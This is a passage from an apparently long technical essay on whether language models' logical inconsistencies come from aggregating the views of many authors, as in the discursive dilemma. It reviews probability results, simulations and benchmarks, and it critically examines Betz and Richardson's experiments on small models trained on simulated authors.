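| 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 12% | 36% | 58% | 78% |
| 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 12% | 34% | 42% | 22% |
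| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 22% | 62% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

In the top row, *p* and *q* each have an even chance of a majority, independently of each other, so both win about a quarter of the time. In a large group, "*p* and *q*" then almost certainly loses, because only about a quarter of the people accept it. In the other rows, the chance of a dilemma moves slowly towards 0 or 100% as the group grows, because the shares of people with each judgment set approach the underlying probabilities. It approaches 100% if *p* and *q* each have a probability above one half and "*p* and *q*" has a probability below one half. A small change in opinion can reverse the trend, as the rows with 0.49 and 0.51 show.

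Greedy decoding depends on the weights themselves and not on a sample of people, so it corresponds to an infinitely large group. In a given context the model therefore either has the dilemma or doesn't, and the uncertainty is about where the weights lie. If every division of the weight among the four groups were equally likely, the chance of the dilemma would be one in eight. To see this, let *a* be the weight on accepting both claims. Its probability density is 3(1 − *a*)², and if *a* is below one half, *p* and *q* both have majorities in a fraction *a*²/(1 − *a*)² of the ways of dividing the rest. Multiplying the two and integrating gives

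∫ 3*a*² d*a* from 0 to ½ = ⅛.

This is only a benchmark, because real opinions are not spread evenly over all the possibilities.

List also considers the case where there is a right answer and people are fairly good at finding it. Suppose *p* and *q* are both true, and each person judges each correctly 60% of the time, independently. Then about 60% of a large group accept *p*, 60% accept *q*, and only 36% accept both, so the dilemma is almost certain. It disappears once people are right more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half), because a majority then accepts both. With ten independent true premises, they must be right more than about 93% of the time. Dietrich and List's more reassuring result doesn't cover the 60% case, because it assumes that individuals are better than chance on every question, and these people are worse than chance on the conjunction.

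*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), the published version of this work, concludes that the dilemma is likely under plausible conditions. For a language model, the worrying case is when most authors accept each of two true claims, but many get one or the other wrong for unrelated reasons. If authors who accept one claim tend to accept the other, more of them accept both, and the risk falls.

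### Dropping the assumption that everyone is alike

Real voters do not all draw their opinions from the same distribution. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let an imaginary adversary assign each person a distribution from a given set, so that people's underlying leanings can be related in any way, and then add independent random variation. They study the highest and lowest chances of an inconsistent verdict that the adversary can produce.

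Their theorem covers any number of premises, any logical link between the premises and one conclusion, and any fixed threshold for each proposition. It assumes that every judgment set has at least some minimum probability. As the number of people *n* grows, the highest and lowest chance must each be exactly zero, shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stay above some positive level.

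In one of Liu and Xia's examples, the adversary can give each person either equal probabilities for all four judgment sets or probabilities of 0.32 for accepting both claims, 0.32 for only *p*, 0.32 for only *q* and 0.04 for neither. Whichever it chooses for each person, the chance of inconsistency stays above a positive level as the group grows. In a second example, each person accepts both claims with a probability of 0.64 or 0.70, the rest is divided equally among the other judgment sets, and the chance of inconsistency shrinks exponentially. The 1/√*n* pattern can occur only when the conclusion is equivalent to a single premise or its negation, as when the group breaks tied votes in favour of the premise but against the conclusion. Exact ties hardly matter for a language model, because its weights can take any value.

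Liu and Xia note that data on real groups are scarce, partly because courts and similar bodies decide few cases and keep their deliberations private. Their results therefore show which distributions of opinion lead to inconsistent group judgments, but not how common those distributions are.

### Rules that are almost always consistent

Another rule might still do better than majority voting and be consistent for nearly every profile. Nehama studied this possibility by assuming that each member independently picks one of the consistent judgment sets, all equally likely. Nehama calls this assumption unrealistic but natural for this kind of work. On the agenda of *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", a rule that is close enough to being both consistent and independent must either resemble an oligarchy or almost always reject one of the premises.

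The larger the group, the fewer departures from consistency and independence the theorem allows. It covers rules that depart from these conditions on less than a fraction *C* × ε⁴/*n*² of profiles, where *n* is the number of people, *C* is a constant, and ε measures how far the rule may be from an oligarchy. For 100 people and ε = 0.1, that fraction is *C* divided by 100 million. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a rule that fails once in a thousand profiles.

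*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed the dependence on group size. It considers rules that treat all three propositions alike, and assumes that individual judgments on *p* and *q* are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. If such a rule is consistent often enough, it must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same verdict, however many people vote. A better way of counting votes on one proposition at a time will therefore not make contradictions very rare when opinions are spread evenly. When opinions are concentrated, as in Liu and Xia's second example, ordinary majority voting may be good enough.

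### Diversity, polarization and many connected claims

A real debate involves many more than three connected claims. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, simulated groups of 51 agents who vote on 20 propositions linked by a network of arguments. Every agent has a view on all 20 propositions, and those views are consistent with all the arguments. The loosest networks allow 4,096 combinations of views, and the tightest allow only 16.

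Kopecky and Betz put agents with similar opinions into the same cluster. They measured diversity as the chance that two agents drawn at random, allowing the same agent to be drawn twice, belong to different clusters. They measured polarization by how much the distances between pairs of agents vary, which is greatest when the group splits into two camps that disagree about everything. Each half of the table summarizes more than 10,000 simulated groups.

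| Level | Consistent majority verdicts, by diversity | Consistent majority verdicts, by polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Inconsistency becomes steadily more common as opinions become more diverse. Strong polarization does not have this effect, but moderately polarized groups are inconsistent about as often as the most diverse ones. Kopecky and Betz attribute this pattern to the size of the clusters. A large cluster of agents who agree on most propositions can determine the majority verdict on those propositions, and the verdicts are consistent with each other because each agent is consistent. A diverse group has many small clusters, so different coalitions decide different questions. In the most extreme polarized groups, the number of agents is odd, so one of the two camps must have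 a majority.

More arguments did not reduce inconsistency. Among highly diverse groups, inconsistency was most common in the tightest networks, where few combinations of verdicts are consistent, so a group is less likely to reach one by chance.

If these results carry over to personas, a model is at greatest risk of inconsistent judgments on subjects where its training text contains many scattered positions. The risk is lower where the text contains two opposed camps, even though they disagree more. Post-training should reduce the risk if, as Kang's findings suggest, it concentrates the weight on similar speakers. A model that gave one cluster a weight of 0.9 would have a diversity below 0.2, in the range where 95% of the simulated groups were consistent. But an algorithm chose the agents' opinions to produce particular levels of diversity and polarization, so the percentages are not estimates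 for real authors.

The assumption that everyone has a view on every issue also matters. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2014) simulates agents who may be undecided. Each agent's theory is the set of possibilities it has not ruled out. Two yes-or-no issues give four possibilities, and an agent who is sure about one issue but undecided about the other leaves two of them open. Agents revise their theories by averaging those of agents who think similarly, and an agent becomes inconsistent if it rules out every possibility.

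The probability of this was below 2%, and it fell further with more issues or larger groups. More issues create more possibilities, and an agent would have to rule out all of them at once. The model also makes every theory except the inconsistent one equally likely at the start, so the average agent leaves each possibility open slightly more often than not, and a large group rarely rules one out. The agents in this model judge whole descriptions of the world, whereas Kopecky and Betz's agents vote on individual sentences. The low probability is therefore no reason to expect a language model to be consistent when it answers one question at a time.

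### How much simulated personas disagree

To apply any of these results, we need to know how a model's personas divide. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 500 people who differed in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Each simulated person judged 131 everyday dilemmas about relationships from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Scores ran from 1 (the poster is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame). They chose dilemmas on which human judges had disagreed and whose average human score was a neutral 3.

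Ideology and personality influenced the scores most. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the author most and libertarian left-wing ones least, while social class made no significant difference. But for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-4-Maverick, every group of personas had an average below 3, so the groups differed only in how much they blamed the author. Qwen3-235B-A22B, by contrast, more often blamed the others.

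If personas mostly lean the same way, the dilemma should be rarer among them than among the people they imitate. Even three groups with different ideologies cannot produce the dilemma if they give the same verdicts. The personas may share a bias because they run on the same network. A shared bias makes a group's judgments more consistent, even when it makes them less accurate.

But these averages can hide a lot of disagreement. Two personas could both average 2.7 over 131 cases and still give opposite verdicts on many of them. Liu and colleagues found enough pairs of personas with conflicting verdicts to stage debates between them. Each case also involves only one question, whereas the discursive dilemma requires several connected ones. And because Liu and colleagues told the models which persona to adopt, their results don't show how much weight each persona has when nobody specifies one.

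A change of role had a clearer effect. GPT-4o's average score was 3.30 when it was told to imagine being the author of the dilemma, and 1.82 when it was told to imagine being the author's opponent. LLaMA-4-Maverick averaged 3.83 and 2.28. One sentence of context reversed the direction of blame, a shift that could give each question a different electorate. But reversing the order of the two possible answers also moved LLaMA-4-Maverick's average, from 2.71 to 3.05. A preference for whichever answer comes first or last explains this better than a change of persona, so not every effect of wording is evidence of shifting weights.

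### An impossibility theorem about hallucination

Another impossibility theorem applies the idea of aggregation to the inside of a model. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction. These parts might be attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Each has some knowledge and "bids" to influence the answer, and an internal account credits or charges it for its contribution. Karpowicz wants four things from this process:

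- *Truthfulness.* Each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others do.
- *Conservation.* The credits and charges sum to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as creating no information from nothing.
- *Participation.* No part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing.
- *Optimality.* The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that these four properties are incompatible when the parts "contest" a fact, which roughly means that all of them hold it and the value of the answer depends on their reports jointly. The proof uses a result about auctions by Green and Laffont. If a process is truthful and always picks the best answer, the charge to each part is determined except for a term that does not depend on that part's own report. For the account to balance, these terms have to add up to a quantity that depends on all the reports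 together. With two parts, one term can depend only on the second report and the other only on the first, so their sum cannot always equal, for example, the product of the two reports. A contested fact creates an interaction of this kind.

The theorem depends heavily on the auction model. Karpowicz points out that the account can balance if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average, or if one of the available answers can express the whole relevant truth. The proof doesn't use participation, so the conflict is among the other three properties. The parts of a network also probably have no incentive to misreport, since training adjusts all of them to reduce the same error.

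A second theorem does not involve the auction. It concerns linear pools, in which the network averages the probabilities given by its parts. Suppose one part gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, so the pool gives it 0.5. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. By this measure, the parts have errors of 0.11 and 2.30, which average about 1.20, while the pool has an error of 0.69. Karpowicz calls the difference excess confidence. It arises because averaging the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.3, which is lower than their ordinary average of 0.5. The difference is zero only if the parts give the correct word the same probability.

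A third theorem shows a similar gap in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer adds up scores from its different parts and then converts the total into probabilities. The size of the gap depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, but this division doesn't affect what the network writes. Karpowicz therefore calls the gap a diagnostic of the accounting and says it doesn't show that an answer is false.

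The gap doesn't show that answers are inconsistent either. If two personas have credences of 0.9 and 0.7 in *p*, and 0.1 and 0.3 in not-*p*, there is a gap, but the pooled credences are coherent, and *p* has the higher credence both in the pool and for each persona. Conversely, if all the personas have credences of 0.7 in *p*, 0.7 in *q* and 0.4 in "*p* and *q*", there is no gap, but a threshold of one half still gives inconsistent answers: yes to *p*, yes to *q* and no to "*p* and *q*". The auction theorem is no closer to the discursive dilemma, because its conflict comes from facts that all the parts share, whereas consistent personas produce an inconsistent majority only when they disagree.

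## An experiment with models trained on simulated authors

Nobody knows the judgment sets of all the people whose writing goes into a commercial language model, so it is hard to tell whether a contradiction in its answers comes from combining their views. Betz and Richardson avoided this problem in their 2022 study by inventing the authors. They decided what each author believed, trained small models only on these authors' texts, and compared the models' beliefs with those of the invented authors.

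### Authors who rank tennis players

The authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations. Betz and Richardson suggest reading the names as tennis players, no two of them the same height, and the relations as "is taller than" and "is smaller than". The language has no words for "and" or "if", but it can express triples like this one:

- Ana is taller than Bea.
- Bea is taller than Cleo.
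- Cleo is taller than Ana.

These sentences form a minimally inconsistent set, which is all that the discursive dilemma requires.

Each author ranked some of the players by height and believed everything that followed from the ranking, so every author was consistent. Authors had no opinion about players they hadn't ranked. Betz and Richardson call a group of authors a society. Within a society, all authors agreed on the order of a certain share of the players (none, a quarter, half or three quarters) and otherwise had their own random rankings.

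In half of the societies, authors could write any comparison they believed. In the other half, they could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart in their own ranking. They still believed the remaining comparisons, and a reader could infer those from the written ones.

Betz and Richardson created 120 societies, five of each of 24 kinds. The kinds differed in the number of authors (5, 15 or 25), the level of agreement among them (four levels) and the rule about what they could write (two rules). Each society produced 101,000 texts, to which its authors contributed equally. The authors wrote only what they believed, and their texts contained short arguments, such as that Ana is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cleo, so Ana is taller than Cleo.

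For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a separate T5 language model, starting from random parameters, to fill gaps in texts and to continue them. To measure a model's beliefs about Ana and Bea, they hid the relation between the two names and looked at the probabilities the model assigned to ways of filling the gap. If "is taller than" got 0.7, they took this as the model's degree of belief that Ana is taller. Each question came with no other text, so nothing in the context indicated which author was writing. This is like asking a chat program each question in a separate conversation.

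### How closely the models followed the votes

Betz and Richardson compared these degrees of belief with the authors' vote ratios. A sentence's vote ratio is the average of the authors' scores for it. An author scores 1 if they believe the sentence and can write it down, 0 if they believe its negation and can write that down, and 0.5 otherwise. If nine of 15 authors would write that Ana is taller than Bea, three would write the opposite and three would write neither, the vote ratio is (9 + 3 × 0.5)/15 = 0.7.

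The table shows the typical gap between a model's degree of belief and the vote ratio (the square root of the average squared difference that Betz and Richardson report). The columns group sentences by the share of authors who had a view they could write down.

| Society | No authors | Up to a third | One to two thirds | Over two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 authors, any comparison | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
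| 15 authors, any comparison | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 25 authors, any comparison | – | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 5 authors, nearby players only | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 15 authors, nearby players only | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 25 authors, nearby players only | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

When most authors had a view, the models matched the votes quite closely. This is good evidence, at least for small models of this kind, for the argument's third premise, that a model combines judgments one proposition at a time. The match was much worse in the first column, which covers pairs of players that no author could write about. The vote ratio for these pairs is 0.5 by definition, so the largest possible gap is also 0.5. Gaps of around 0.4 mean that the models were often nearly certain about comparisons that no author ever made.

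Betz and Richardson then sampled triples of sentences that could not all be true and checked whether the models' degrees of belief in them were too high. Some models failed on up to one triple in five. Models tended to fail more often when the vote ratios of their society also failed more often, with a correlation of 0.54. For lack of another explanation, Betz and Richardson took this as strong evidence that the models' inconsistencies came from combining judgments sentence by sentence.

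A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained. The way Betz and Richardson counted failures also allows other explanations.

### What counted as a violation

Betz and Richardson's test adds up the two lowest of the three degrees of belief. If the sum is more than 1, the model has violated the constraint. In their example of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the two lowest add up to 1.2, so the degree of violation is 0.2.

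The constraint comes from fuzzy logic, which allows claims to be partly true. It follows if "A and B" is exactly as true as the less true of A and B. Two claims with values of 0.7 and 0.8 then have a joint value of 0.7, and since together they imply that the third claim is false, the third can have a value of at most 0.3. If 0.7 and 0.8 are probabilities instead, the probability that both claims are true may be only 0.5, so the third can have a probability of up to 0.5.

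Ten consistent authors are enough to produce the numbers in the example.

| Number of authors | Ranking, tallest first | Ana taller than Bea | Bea taller than Cleo | Cleo taller than Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bea, Cleo, Ana | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | Cleo, Ana, Bea | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | Ana, Bea, Cleo | yes | yes | no |
| Share who say yes | | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The shares are a weighted average of complete and consistent views, so they are probabilistically coherent. Coherence requires only that the three numbers add up to no more than 2, because every ranking makes at least one of the claims false. A model that reproduced these shares perfectly would count as violating the constraint, even though its probabilities would be coherent.

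A violation does not always lead to contradictory yes-or-no answers either. With shares of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the two lowest add up to 1.1, but the majority rejects the first claim, so its three verdicts are consistent. If each of the three claims has majority support, however, the two lowest shares must add up to more than 1. The test therefore detects every discursive dilemma on these triples, along with many cases that are not dilemmas.

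To get an idea of how many, suppose that a very large number of authors rank all the players at random. Every vote ratio is then close to one half, and the result depends on how far each one lies above or below it. Any two of the three deviations have a correlation of −1/3, because an author who accepts one claim in the cycle is less likely to accept another. It follows that the three sums of two deviations are uncorrelated and, in a very large group, independent. A violation occurs when all three sums are positive, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. The probability that the majority accepts all three claims is only

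1/8 − 3 arcsin(1/3)/(4π) ≈ 4.4%.

In this benchmark, the majority verdicts don't contradict each other in nearly two thirds of the violations. One in five is therefore an upper limit on how often the worst models would have contradicted themselves on such a triple if they had to answer yes or no, and the true rate may be much lower.

This weakens the diagnosis but doesn't refute it. Betz and Richardson showed that their models roughly average the simulated authors' views where most of those authors have a view, but their test doesn't distinguish contradictory verdicts from harmless averages.

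### Silence and error

Another problem arises in the societies where authors could only compare nearby players. Suppose all the authors in such a society agree that Ana is 30 places above Bea and Bea is 30 places above Cleo. Ana and Cleo are 60 places apart, so nobody can write that Ana is taller than Cleo. The vote ratios for the three claims in the cycle are then 1, 1 and 0.5, because silence counts as 0.5. Even though the authors agree about everything, the two lowest ratios add up to 1.5, which is a serious violation, and the total of 2.5 is also probabilistically incoherent.

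A model trained on the simulated authors' texts would show the same pattern if it learned the two comparisons they made but failed to draw the conclusion. That would be a failure of inference, not an effect of combining opinions. Betz and Richardson found that, other things being equal, models were more incoherent when their training texts left out such conclusions. These unstated conclusions may explain some of the correlation between models and societies, since they can raise the violation rate in both.

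Authors who have no opinion about some players cause a different problem. They never write about those players, so a model that predicts the texts perfectly will reflect only the authors who do. Suppose that one author compares only Ana and Bea and ranks Ana higher, a second compares only Bea and Cleo and ranks Bea higher, and a third compares only Cleo and Ana and ranks Cleo higher. Each of these claims appears in the texts and its negation never does, so the model should assign all three a probability of 1. Its beliefs would then be inconsistent, although no two of the authors disagree. As with questions whose wording shifts the weights, the model's answer to each question reflects a different mix of authors, but here the cause is that the authors write about different things. This inconsistency does come from combining consistent authors, but it is not List and Pettit's discursive dilemma,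 which assumes that everyone votes on everything.

Plain error is another possible cause. A model that had learned nothing about heights would have unrelated degrees of belief in the three claims, each equally likely to lie a given distance above or below 0.5. Two of the eight combinations of above and below violate the constraint: all three above 0.5, and only the one closest to 0.5 below it. Such a model would fail on one triple in four, not much worse than the one in five for the worst of the trained models. Betz and Richardson chose the players in their test sentences at random, regardless of what the simulated authors could write about them, so the test probably included many comparisons on which the models were guessing.

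The models' errors could also produce some of the correlation. When authors disagree a lot, their vote ratios violate the constraint more often, and their texts are probably also harder to learn from. A sharper test would check whether a model violates the constraint on the same triples as its own society's votes, since guessing would not produce that match.

### Training a model on its own texts

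Betz and Richardson also tried to remove the inconsistencies. They based their method on reflective equilibrium, which the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described as a way to justify beliefs. A person using it compares their beliefs and revises them until they fit together. In Betz and Richardson's version for language models, one round of self-training has four steps.

1. The program draws 200 prompts from sentences that the model strongly believes.
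2. The model continues each prompt in five ways.
3. The program discards malformed sentences and keeps only those from texts with at least six well-formed sentences and a probability score in the top 15%.
4. It hides the relation in each remaining sentence and trains the model to fill it in.

Suppose a model strongly believes that Ana is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cleo, but thinks that Cleo is probably taller than Ana. It has learned patterns of argument from its training texts, so after stating the first two beliefs it may well write that Ana is taller than Cleo. Training on this sentence then increases the model's belief in it. Betz and Richardson found that the generated texts contained sentences the model disbelieved when asked about them alone, and that far more sentences followed from earlier ones than contradicted them.

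After 600 rounds, violations had fallen sharply. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed strongly and compared only nearby players, the rate fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable gain, so longer training alone did not explain the improvement.

A model could also pass the test by giving up its opinions, since degrees of belief of 0.5 never violate the constraint. Betz and Richardson therefore tracked how far the models' beliefs were from 0.5. Models that started out overconfident compared with the votes at first became much less certain, then gradually regained certainty. Some ended up more certain than the votes. The changes shrank over time, and the beliefs appeared to settle.

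Self-training helped, but this does not confirm that the models were inconsistent because their authors disagreed. Self-training makes a model write out conclusions, which would also help if the problem were that the authors had left those conclusions unstated. It helped most in societies whose authors disagreed strongly and in those whose authors could only compare nearby players, so both causes may have contributed.

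### Degrees of belief in the companion study

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested the models' probabilities more directly. They trained 60 new models, each on 100,000 texts by 15 authors who agreed on how to rank between 5% and 75% of the players. This time they also measured conditional beliefs by placing other sentences before the question. For most of their metrics, they expressed a rule as an equation and averaged the squared difference between its two sides over 1,024 random cases.

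| Rule | What it requires | After training on the authors' texts | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | beliefs in a sentence and its negation add up to 1 | satisfied | unchanged |
| Commutation | the order of the preceding sentences makes no difference | poorly satisfied | better |
| Multiplication | belief in *p* given *q*, times belief in *q*, equals belief in *q* given *p*, times belief in *p* | poorly satisfied | better |
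| Reflexivity | a sentence has a probability of 1 if the context already contains it | poorly satisfied | still poor |
| Entailment | a conclusion has a probability of 1 after its premises | poorly satisfied | no better overall |
| Transitivity | belief in a conclusion is at least the product of the beliefs in its two premises | over 15% of cases violated in some models | fewer violations |

Some of these results are weak evidence about the models' rationality. A model satisfies the complement rule almost automatically once it has learned that only two relations can fill the gap. Betz and Richardson suspect that the models fail reflexivity only because the training texts hardly ever repeat a sentence. Models broke the entailment rule mainly when they had strongly disbelieved the conclusion beforehand.

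The transitivity rule has the same weakness as the test in the earlier study. In the example with ten authors, the product for "Ana is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Cleo" is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, but only two of the ten authors (0.2) think Ana is taller than Cleo. This breaks the rule, although coherence requires only 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2. Betz and Richardson point out that the rule is not a law of probability.

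Multiplication does follow from the laws of probability, so the failures there are more informative. Two of the ten authors believe both that Ana is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cleo. In a mixture that updates its weights by Bayes' rule, the two sides of the equation are 2/7 × 0.7 and 2/5 × 0.5, which both equal 0.2. A model that ignored the preceding sentence would also pass, because both sides would be 0.5 × 0.7. Averaging complete and consistent views would therefore not by itself break the rule, whether or not the model learns from the context. Betz and Richardson think the incoherence fits their earlier account of sentence-by-sentence aggregation, but it suggests a further cause, such as missing opinions or imperfect learning.

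In the companion study, Betz and Richardson also tested how models respond to new information. After 300 rounds of self-training, they introduced a sentence that contradicted a claim all the simulated authors had agreed on, and put it into a fifth of the prompts. The models came to believe the sentence and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but they also changed conditional beliefs that should have stayed the same. Betz and Richardson call them noisy Bayesian agents at most. When they replaced the newly generated texts with a record of the model's earlier beliefs, adding the new sentence made the model inconsistent and almost completely uncertain, and the transitivity measures more than quadrupled.

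### Evidence from ordinary language

Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the language is only just rich enough for the discursive dilemma, that they tested one type of small model, and that they did not vary the self-training procedure systematically. In its summary, DebateLab@KIT describes the experiments as confirming that discursive dilemmas can explain a model's inconsistencies, but the test for violations cannot support that strong a claim.

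No direct replication in natural language seems to exist, but later studies have tested parts of the account. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models follow the frequencies in their training text. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, written out step by step in English. When the wrong solutions all followed one systematic rule for each type of problem, the models gave the correct solution between 44% and 49% of the probability shared by the two, close to an even split. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, measured against every error that could have occurred. Systematic errors thus got about as much probability as their frequency in the training text would predict, while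 random errors got less. One systematic rule of a different kind was an exception and also got less.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on simple English sentences about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each had only a fifth of the facts right and made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but with ordinary sampling its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Greedy decoding did better because the experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, which left the correct answer as the most common one. The model also did well when each expert knew very little but wrote mostly about what they knew. Experts' silence about what they don't know can therefore make a model more accurate, although it can also make it inconsistent. Abreu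 and colleagues scored each fact separately, so their results don't show whether the model's answers were consistent with each other.

Related self-training methods exist for natural language. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues have models identify implications of their own text and contradictions within it, then use these for further training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links reflective equilibrium in large language models to more accurate and truthful answers.

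The closest test of the diagnosis itself is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of 50 items, many times, in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more inhabitants and which isotope had the longer half-life. In the car task, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

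Such patterns should be rare if a model has a single ranking and its choices are merely noisy. If such a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Chawla and colleagues found significantly larger departures from this rule than a single ranking allows. The departures remained when they analyzed each question wording and each order of the two options separately. They also fitted a mixture of several rankings, each with its own weight and some noise, and found that it predicted held-back choices better than a single ranking.

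We would expect this if a model's choices came from several consistent points of view, and Chawla and colleagues make the same comparison with voting. But they say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. They also name two other possible sources of such patterns, comparison along several dimensions and correlated noise, and the better fit of a mixture does not rule out either one. For the populations of US cities, the method found the equivalent of almost five equally weighted rankings in OLMo 3 7B, which look more like different ways of guessing than different people's opinions.

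In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found just one ranking. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, had a single ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The departures from consistent choice were significant in all 28 combinations, and a mixture of rankings cannot explain them in the eight that had only one.

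## What consistency tests of current models show

Researchers can't look up the weight of each persona in a commercial model, so they have to infer the cause of a contradiction from the kind of question that produces it. The model may be combining consistent personas whose weights stay the same across questions, combining consistent personas whose weights change with the question, or making mistakes in logic, arithmetic or recall that have nothing to do with personas.

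### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | Fixed weights | Changing weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts both a proposition and its negation | impossible | possible | possible |
| It accepts "*p* and *q*" but rejects *p* | impossible | possible | possible |
| It accepts a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions | possible | possible | possible |
| The probabilities of its answers are incoherent | impossible | possible | possible |
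| It fails more often where authors disagree | expected | expected | not expected |
| It fails more often on harder questions | not expected | not expected | expected |
| It fails less often when one conversation covers all the questions | expected | expected | possible |

The first three rows are about a model's most probable answers, because sampling one answer per question can produce any of these contradictions under all three explanations.

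These predictions make fixed weights easier to rule out than to confirm, because a failure on three linked propositions fits every explanation. Changing weights and error are harder to tell apart, but weights should change when a question's wording suggests a different kind of speaker, whereas errors should become more common when the wording is harder to process.

### Negation and entailment

Gu and Chen's 350 families of reworded questions are a good test of fixed weights because every version either means the same as the original or reverses it. A model with fixed weights would give the same answer to equivalent questions and the opposite answer to reversed ones, so if it got the original right, it would get the whole family right.

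| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, extended reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini (always reasons) | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Every model tested gives some inconsistent answers, and the pattern suggests mistakes rather than changes of persona. When Gu and Chen put a question into the passive voice, GPT-5.4-mini still got 98.7% of the pairs right. When they replaced a conditional with its contrapositive (for example, "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining"), it got only 72.4% right. A contrapositive is harder to process, but it gives little sign that someone with different opinions is speaking.

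Extended reasoning greatly helped GPT-5.4-mini, which also suggests that the problem was limited skill. GPT-5.4 showed no overall benefit, because reasoning raised its score on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The second score fell because the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 such questions. Gu and Chen count these families as inconsistent, but wrongly declining to answer makes a model's judgment set incomplete, not necessarily contradictory.

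Base models do worse on negation, though on a different kind of test. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the openings "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a" and measured how acceptable "dog" was as the next word. It should be acceptable after exactly one of them. The models met this requirement better than an uninformed guess in only 16 to 23% of cases. They did about as badly on pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", at 9 to 32%.

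The next word mostly reflects what people write. If it expressed a judgment instead, fixed weights would rule out these failures. Few people write "A Golden Retriever is not a" unless they are correcting someone or joking, so the opening changes the mix of likely speakers. The entailment results show the same problem. A model that rates "dog" as acceptable should also rate "mammal" as acceptable, but the share of cases meeting this condition fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45% for the largest. The larger models had shifted probability from "mammal" to "dog", perhaps because writers usually choose the more specific word. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

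These tests differ too much from Gu and Chen's to show how much of the improvement comes from post-training. Some older evidence suggests that post-training helps. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, or worse, and only instruction fine-tuning reduced the problem. It also cites Elkins and Chun (2026), who found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. A model that overlooks the word "not" will give the same answer to a proposition and its negation, regardless of how its personas are distributed.

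### Premises and conclusions in medicine

To judge whether a clinical trial is likely to be biased, medical reviewers answer specific questions about it, and a published rule turns their answers into a verdict in each of five domains. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic? (2026)* compares the verdicts this rule produces from ten models' answers with the verdicts the same models gave directly.

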